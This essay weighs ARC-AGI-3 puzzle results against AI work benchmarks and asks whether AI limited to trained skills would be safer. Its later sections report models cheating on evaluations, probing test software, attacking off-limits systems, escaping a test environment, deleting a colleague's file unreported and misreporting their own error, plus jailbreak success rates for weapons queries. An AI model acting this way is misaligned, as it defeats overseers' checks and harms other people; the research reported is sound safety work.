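*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes how the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules learned in earlier ones. After the easy opening level, random moves should not beat any level even in a million attempts. The designers considered two games too similar if one short program could solve both.

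The score depends on how many actions the machine uses compared with people playing for the first time. The Decoder explains that the formula squares this efficiency to penalize brute force, so a machine that needs twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. The human standard was originally the second-best of ten players, but ARC Prize later changed it to the median player because a single lucky run could set the old standard.

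Humans can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but ordinary people often fail. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game and $5 for each one they solved. At least two people beat each game, but on the 25 public games, players won only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%, so a score near 100% is far above an ordinary person's.

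### From below 1% to 99.9%

The best scores rose very quickly in 2026.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best models tested | below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that ARC Prize's test harness caused much of it. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it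 produced about a sixth as much output.

Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said it would be unfair to use a harness that was built for the test or contained knowledge of it, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. ARC Prize now publishes results for both arrangements.

GPT-6 Astra gained even more. At "high" reasoning effort, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, which also cost less than half as much to run. Both harnesses ran the same model without giving it any information about the games, so the difference came from what the model could carry over from one move to the next. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at most puzzles. The lower score partly measures how well the model can write notes that it can use without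 remembering its earlier reasoning.

Better memory alone could not have produced the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and scored only 38.3%, on games that seem to have been easier than the private ones. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness that preserves its work when reasoning effort was set to "none". This complicates the explanation that preserved reasoning made the difference, because a model at that setting has little private reasoning to preserve. A complete record of its moves and any rules it wrote down may have been nearly enough. In any case, the memory only had to last for one game, whereas learning a job takes months.

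Astra could also have become good at this kind of game through practice. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour codes in its reasoning without being given them, which suggests it had seen many such puzzles in training. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept the scored games private and says Astra made real progress towards generalization. But a laboratory could create thousands of practice games, so part of the 99.9% may reflect crystallized skill at puzzle games.

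Results were less impressive when Epoch AI tested models on a richer game, *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top human players. However, this compares Astra with experts, while ARC-AGI-3 compares models with beginners.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as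 the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Scale AI, which helped to develop the index, said these would have earned Manus $1,720, so their average price was less than half the average for the whole index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026, though news reports at the time gave 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

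The sixfold increase between those dates reflects better tools and higher spending as well as better models. The newer agents worked for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized their work before they submitted it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

The failures were often obvious to a professional. One task was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 was supposed to build and render a 3D model of a bathroom, but it built a malformed one and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render. An automated judge that could not use the software well estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%,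 nearly three times the human judges' figure.

### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the work of its own staff. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Mantell and Stewart say each model got its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee, then had one attempt without help.

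The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) emphasize in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score doesn't mean 65% of the work was done. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

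The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. By late November, Epoch had tested newer versions of the two leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard either.

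Epoch's test leaves out work that models can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. A low score on the remaining tasks is therefore compatible with steady progress in automating the job.

### Shorter tasks and harder professional ones

Models do much better when a task is self-contained. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of realistic, well-specified job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to write. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on these tasks by February. The same model had an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which requires completing whole commissions to a client's satisfaction.

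*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, shows how much AI's success rate depends on the standard used. Judges scored AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without editing. By late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, according to Fortune (2026), but their chance of reaching 9 was never above 50%. Epoch's 65% is similar only by coincidence, because it counts requirements met rather than usable pieces of work.

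Models score much lower on tests of difficult professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* contains 50 tax assignments that require agents to search clients' records and find issues the client may have missed. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, although safety systems that blocked some tasks lowered its score. Surge AI sells training environments, and GDPx deliberately covers fields that challenge the best models, so neither test measures how much ordinary work AI can do.

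### Was fluid intelligence sufficient, or necessary?

The most useful comparisons use one model's results on both novel puzzles and real work, but few models have both. Simon Willison noted in September that Fable 5, the top model on freelance projects, had no published ARC-AGI-3 score.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 6.3% of freelance projects |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no freelance result published by July |
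| Claude Fable 5 | none published by September | 15.8% of freelance projects |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% | 65% of Epoch's requirements, 4.8% of tax attempts |

Astra's results suggest that fluid intelligence, as ARC-AGI-3 measures it, is not enough for professional work. Astra probably falls short partly because it lacks knowledge and practice, as one would expect in tax. But the mistake with the token budget looks like poor reasoning about an unexpected result, which is close to what fluid intelligence is supposed to prevent.

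The games may not reveal this weakness because they make mistakes easy to notice. A wrong theory about a game soon leads to a move that doesn't work, and a level ends only when the player has won. But nothing in Astra's experiment showed that the setup was at fault. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. So the failures at work could mean that jobs require more than fluid intelligence, or that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of it.

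Partial automation clearly did not require AI to play ARC-AGI-3's games at a human level, which bears on whether fluid intelligence is necessary. GPT-5.5 could barely play the games, yet it matched professionals on 15 of the 240 freelance projects. The models that did well on GDPval and in the MIT study also date from before any model scored 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to the test's design paper, published when scores were that low, it was widely recognized that agents would transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy".

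However, these earlier models had some fluid intelligence, which ARC Prize has credited to reasoning models since OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress on the older grid puzzles. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can also hide ability, because the scoring squares the ratio of actions and so gives almost no credit to a slow player who eventually wins. An employer may not mind if a program tries ten wrong settings before it finds the right one, as long as the mistakes do little harm. GPT-5.5 also scored its 0.4% in a harness that deleted its reasoning, but even tripling that score, as OpenAI did with the later model's, would give only about 1%.

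Success on 6% of freelance projects is also far short of transformative automation. Only a model that scored low on puzzles but did most jobs well would show that trained skill is enough. Such a model is becoming less likely to appear, because the leading models now adapt well to new games and developers have no commercial reason to remove that ability.

### Why the comparison is hard to interpret

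AI abilities have improved together, so it is hard to attribute better results on real work to any one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported record results in computer use, browsing, software engineering and science along with the ARC-AGI-3 score. On ExploitGym, a security test, Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra also did better on freelance work, either better software skills or better adaptation could explain the improvement.

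The work tests also require abilities that the games do not. Many freelance projects require an agent to see fine visual detail and operate design software, and the Center for AI Safety considers computer use the weakest skill of today's agents. In Scale AI's analysis of the first results, 36% of failed submissions included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos. These failures are weak evidence of how the agents would handle an unfamiliar problem.

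Epoch's February test included a familiar task that models could not do. A researcher asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes a person about two hours of tedious clicking. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave even odds that agents would manage the whole task by mid-2028. Copying footnotes doesn't require originality, and more practice with the software might well fix the problem.

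Projects that take people longer also don't seem to be harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the professionals' working time increased. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. If a shortage of fluid intelligence were the main obstacle, we might expect AI to do worst on long projects, because they offer more chances for surprises. The pattern suggests that skill in each field matters more than fluid intelligence.

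Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving Astra the same freelance projects under both harnesses, one that keeps its earlier reasoning and one that doesn't. Its knowledge and software skills would stay the same, while its score on unfamiliar games would differ by more than 35 points. If its automation rate hardly changed, that would suggest that whatever raises the puzzle score contributes little to paid work. A large fall without the earlier reasoning would be less informative, because the model would also lose its record of what the client wanted.

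Even a perfect score on all these tests would leave much of the economy's work untested. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Use and profits

AI's economic effects have been small compared with its test scores, partly because people have to find and fix its mistakes. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that each take a person an hour, and AI does 65 of them well enough to use. If the firm can't tell which 65, someone has to check them all. At 15 minutes per check, checking takes 25 hours and redoing the failures takes 35, so the firm saves 40 of the original 100 hours. If it insists on excellent work and AI succeeds only half the time, it saves 25 hours. Hong and colleagues similarly expect much more economic impact once models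 pass the human standard on whole tasks, because employers can then stop repairing the output.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Since the same models are available to all of them, the difference must come from how well the models suit each industry's work and how quickly firms reorganize. The national figure is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do.

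Profits are even harder to interpret. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. Some of the others may have used AI badly or only for minor tasks. But a company can also automate a lot without earning more, because if its competitors buy the same model, they may all cut their prices.

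## Whether automation without fluid intelligence would be safer

AI that could do only what developers had trained it to do would spread through the economy more slowly than AI that adapts on its own. Some researchers think it would be safer because developers could test each system on its intended work, people would still make decisions in unfamiliar situations, and governments would have time to react. Others expect that AI with only trained skills would still cause serious harm.

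### Services with limits

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design, and no single machine has to do everything. Together, the services eventually cover whatever people want done, including developing new services.

Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A translation program turns one text into another and then stops. It may need deep knowledge of history and psychology to translate well, but a plan for changing the world would not improve its translations, so training does not select for one. Drexler also separates the development of a system from its use, much as Chollet separates a learner from the skill program it produces. A company can use a powerful learning process to build a product that does not learn, then test the product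 before release. It can also have independently built systems check each other's work.

Copies of a system can pool what they learn, as self-driving cars do. If developers promptly correct each new error, the chance that a given copy out of N will be the first to make it is about 1 in N. With a million cars, a new kind of mistake might cause one accident instead of a million. But this safeguard fails if many copies face the same event at once, as Waymo's cars did after fireworks in San Francisco, or if the first mistake is catastrophic.

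Drexler expected people to keep control of strategy. Competition pushes armies and firms to let machines make split-second decisions, but strategic decisions are less urgent, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it. He did not think this made the future safe. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected people to build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevented it.

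In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The safety argument is weaker now because a single language model can translate, write programs and control robots. A bookkeeping service built on one therefore also contains a lot of knowledge about chemistry and hacking, and its instructions and tools limit it much more than its abilities do.

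### Two routes to advanced AI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions, as he explained in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo later contrasted task-based and generalization-based routes to advanced AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task, much as engineers had to find a separate way to apply electricity to each use. In the generalization-based approach, a system learns to handle new tasks with little or no task-specific training, as people do.

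Ngo thought the task-based route might automate most tasks even in medicine, law and mathematics, given the right data. He doubted it would soon produce a good chief executive. The job depends on the company's culture, its competitors, its government and how these will change, which is too much to simulate, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. He expected that systems that generalize would master such jobs before task-based systems did.

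If Ngo is right, task-based AI would leave people in the most powerful jobs the longest, which supports Drexler's view. But anyone who wanted to automate those jobs would have a strong reason to build AI that generalizes. Ngo also saw the two routes as ends of a spectrum. Today's leading models are somewhere between them, because developers train them on many specific tasks partly to make them better at new ones.

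### Progress at the pace of deployment

Even fully automated AI research might not produce broad abilities quickly. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can become good at most things only through practice, and that a data centre does not contain the material to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiation, for example, but few complete records of negotiations. A more efficient learner would still need relevant material to learn from.

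Reed does not expect simulations to solve this problem either. An automated researcher could not tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic without observing real ones. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some information also doesn't exist in advance, such as how customers will react to a product that nobody has sold yet. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI would keep improving its test scores without becoming much better at real work.

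If AI lacked fluid intelligence, developers would have to put it to work in real businesses, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Reed also suspects that if a dangerous AI escaped from a data centre, its plans would fail as soon as it tried them.

Reed warns that this may be wishful thinking. Four months after the essay appeared, GPT-6 Astra mastered private games it had not seen before, which suggests that a model can learn some new things without a long period of deployment. But a game reliably signals success, which a business usually doesn't, so this result weakens the argument about learning more than the argument about markets. Reed also makes an exception for programming, where the internet is full of finished work, and that exception covers much of what a hacker needs.

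### Misusing what people already know

Liang, whose model treats novelty as the limit on AI-assisted work, infers that a dangerous AI could not quickly give itself new abilities, because each research breakthrough depends on the previous one and adding more copies of the AI doesn't shorten the sequence. People would therefore see warning signs. But Liang also expects AI to be "terrifyingly effective at exploiting everything humanity has already discovered", because repeating a known cyberattack, making a weapon from known biology or using a known method of manipulation takes no breakthrough.

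Liang also expected AI to be mediocre at the frontier. That stopped describing the best models well eight months later, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it could still describe AI without fluid intelligence. The warning signs may not last long, though. Liang points out that a system could work through a sequence of insights very quickly. At 100 times human speed, successive discoveries that would take humans a year would take less than four days.

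Safeguards against misuse are imperfect. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, puts the chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break through a model's safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95% chance with Gemini. However, the developer might notice and block the user, and a user who got an answer would still be far from having a weapon.

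The risk that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on whether it can solve unfamiliar problems. A program that knew only bookkeeping would be safer because it would lack the necessary knowledge, but a model trained to do most jobs would have a chemist's knowledge with or without fluid intelligence.

### Whether defenders benefit as much

Much defensive work is also routine. Suppose security researchers know of 500 weaknesses that a company's computers might have, and the company has fixed all but five. A human attacker with time to try ten of the 500 has about a 10% chance of finding one that still works. A machine can try all 500, so it is certain to find one. But the company can use a similar machine to find and fix the last five, which leaves an attacker who cannot invent new methods with no weakness to exploit. Defenders could never finish the list if attackers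 could keep finding new weaknesses.

Companies leave known weaknesses open because a repair might interrupt production or because the manufacturer no longer supports the equipment. Attackers don't need anyone's permission to act. They can also easily tell whether an attack worked, while a defender can't be sure that no way in remains, so developers of attacking systems have a clearer score to train on.

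Defenders face a bigger disadvantage in biology. An attacker could spread a known virus using existing knowledge, but if no vaccine exists, defenders would have to discover one, test it on people and manufacture it. AI that was good only at known tasks would help with testing and manufacturing but much less with discovery. Such AI would therefore favour defenders where they can quickly apply an existing remedy, and attackers where the remedy still needs research.

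### Competent failure outside training

AI can also cause unintended harm if its skills still work in an unforeseen situation but its training about limits does not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by asking models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The rules state which systems the models may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

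Testing before release offers little protection against such failures, because testers would have to think of the situation first. Passing the case to a person helps only if the software detects that something unusual has happened. Drexler suggested building systems from components trained on a wider range of situations. This works for events that are rare in the system's own setting but common elsewhere. For example, children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a car could use a model of human behaviour trained on both.

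More fluid intelligence would not necessarily have made the model behave better. A model with more of it might have worked out that the test was broken and told the staff, or it might have found a way into the infrastructure. Its choice would have depended on whether its training had taught it to respect the rules even when they prevented success.

### Learning to game the score

Reinforcement learning can teach a model reward hacking, because any shortcut that earns a high score becomes more likely. Automating the economy one task at a time would require a huge number of scoring programs. If a developer built 10,000 training environments and 1% had a flaw the model could exploit, the model would have 100 opportunities to learn that cheating raises its score.

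Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five models AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were off limits. When AISI asked about this behaviour afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own software.

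Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times. In one example, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The table shows the share of runs in which agents cheated.

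| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Fluid intelligence does not seem to be the main cause of cheating. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and its cheating rate, and thinks that training methods matter a great deal. A later version of the model that mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. But more capable models may also be better at hiding their cheating, in which case tests would miss more of it.

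Cheating weakens the argument that developers can make trained systems safe by testing them first. A developer who relied on the pass rates in Kouremetis's study would overestimate the models' honest success rate by more than half. Cheating in training may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites research from Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat later engaged in more serious misconduct. It also reports that a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security test.

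### Losing influence gradually

People could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice matter, but companies also need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Once machines can do this work more cheaply, companies that insist on human control will lose business to competitors that don't.

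Governments may also have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on public support. Suppose a government gets $800 billion of its $1 trillion revenue from wages and household spending. If automation reduces that amount to $200 billion while taxes on AI companies bring in $1.3 trillion, the government's revenue rises by 50%, but the share from ordinary people falls from 80% to 13%. Police and soldiers can currently refuse to act against the public, but much of their work is routine, so AI with only trained skill might be able to replace them and remove that protection.

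If machines lacked the fluid intelligence to do novel work, people would keep some bargaining power and influence, though possibly only a small group would. In the growth model with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose novel work is 5% of the economy and automated work increases 100-fold. If displaced workers can't do novel work, output rises 17-fold, and the few people who can do it receive 84% of all income, assuming pay reflects what their work adds. If everyone can do it equally well, output rises 83-fold and human work earns 21% of income, shared across the whole workforce.

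In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize, protest and change the law. They may do so before much automation has happened, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But the response may have to come early, because a strike has little effect once the employer can run the business without the strikers.

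### How long the safer period would last

The benefits of limited systems would end once AI could adapt quickly to new work. If trained skill is enough to automate AI research, as Forethought expects, automated researchers might soon invent an AI that learns efficiently. Drexler likewise thought basic AI research could speed itself up without general agents and with relatively little human guidance.

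Suppose trained systems would need 15 years to take over most jobs, but automated research would produce an efficient learner in three. At a steady pace, only a fifth of the automation would happen during the safer period. Reed's argument gives a reason to expect slower progress, because the new learner would still need experience of each job. But the learner would become dangerous before it had all that experience, since tests done before release are much less informative about a system that keeps learning afterwards.

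This disagreement affects what governments should regulate. If the efficient learner comes first, governments need to watch how laboratories use AI in their own research. Reed thinks the growing attention to this internal use may be misplaced, and that control over deployment and data matters more.

Prolonging the safer period would now mean not using an ability that the leading models already have. Some employers might do this anyway, since a fixed system that does one job is easier to test and may be cheaper to run. A laboratory trying to automate its own research has much less reason to do so.

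### Workers and governments in a slower transition

A slow transition gives workers time to adjust. If 3% of an occupation's original workforce retires each year, 60% will have left after 20 years without anyone losing a job, but only 6% after two years. However, automation by training can be slow across the economy and sudden within an occupation. Once a developer has a good bookkeeping model, the developer can run copies for every employer that wants one. Bookkeepers might have two years to find other work even if automating the whole economy took twenty. They would at least have other occupations to move into, though they might retrain for the next one to be automated.

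Liang expects workers with routine, easily checked tasks to lose the most, while people who do novel work keep an advantage. People who can write clear instructions and tests for AI may gain. Reed says companies that hold records of real work could also gain, because developers need those records for training. The workers who produced the records may get nothing if their employer owns them.

Slow automation can also displace people without making society much richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation", and Liang thinks the risk is greatest when a machine is barely good enough for the job. If a machine does a $60,000 job for $57,000, the employer saves $3,000, which is far too little to compensate the worker for losing $60,000. A long transition could also discourage people from learning skills they expect machines to acquire, even while employers still need them.

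Governments would have time to learn from the first occupations affected, improve unemployment support and shift taxes from wages to profits while most voters still had jobs and bargaining power. But each wave of job losses might affect too few people to create political pressure for change, and the losses could be concentrated in a few regions.

Existing taxes may also encourage employers to replace workers with machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must pay social contributions and obey labour laws for human workers, while AI has few equivalent costs. If contributions raise the cost of a $60,000 worker to $66,000, an employer saves money by using a $63,000 machine, even though the machine costs more than the worker's pay. The government loses the contributions and the worker's income tax, and may also have to pay unemployment benefits.
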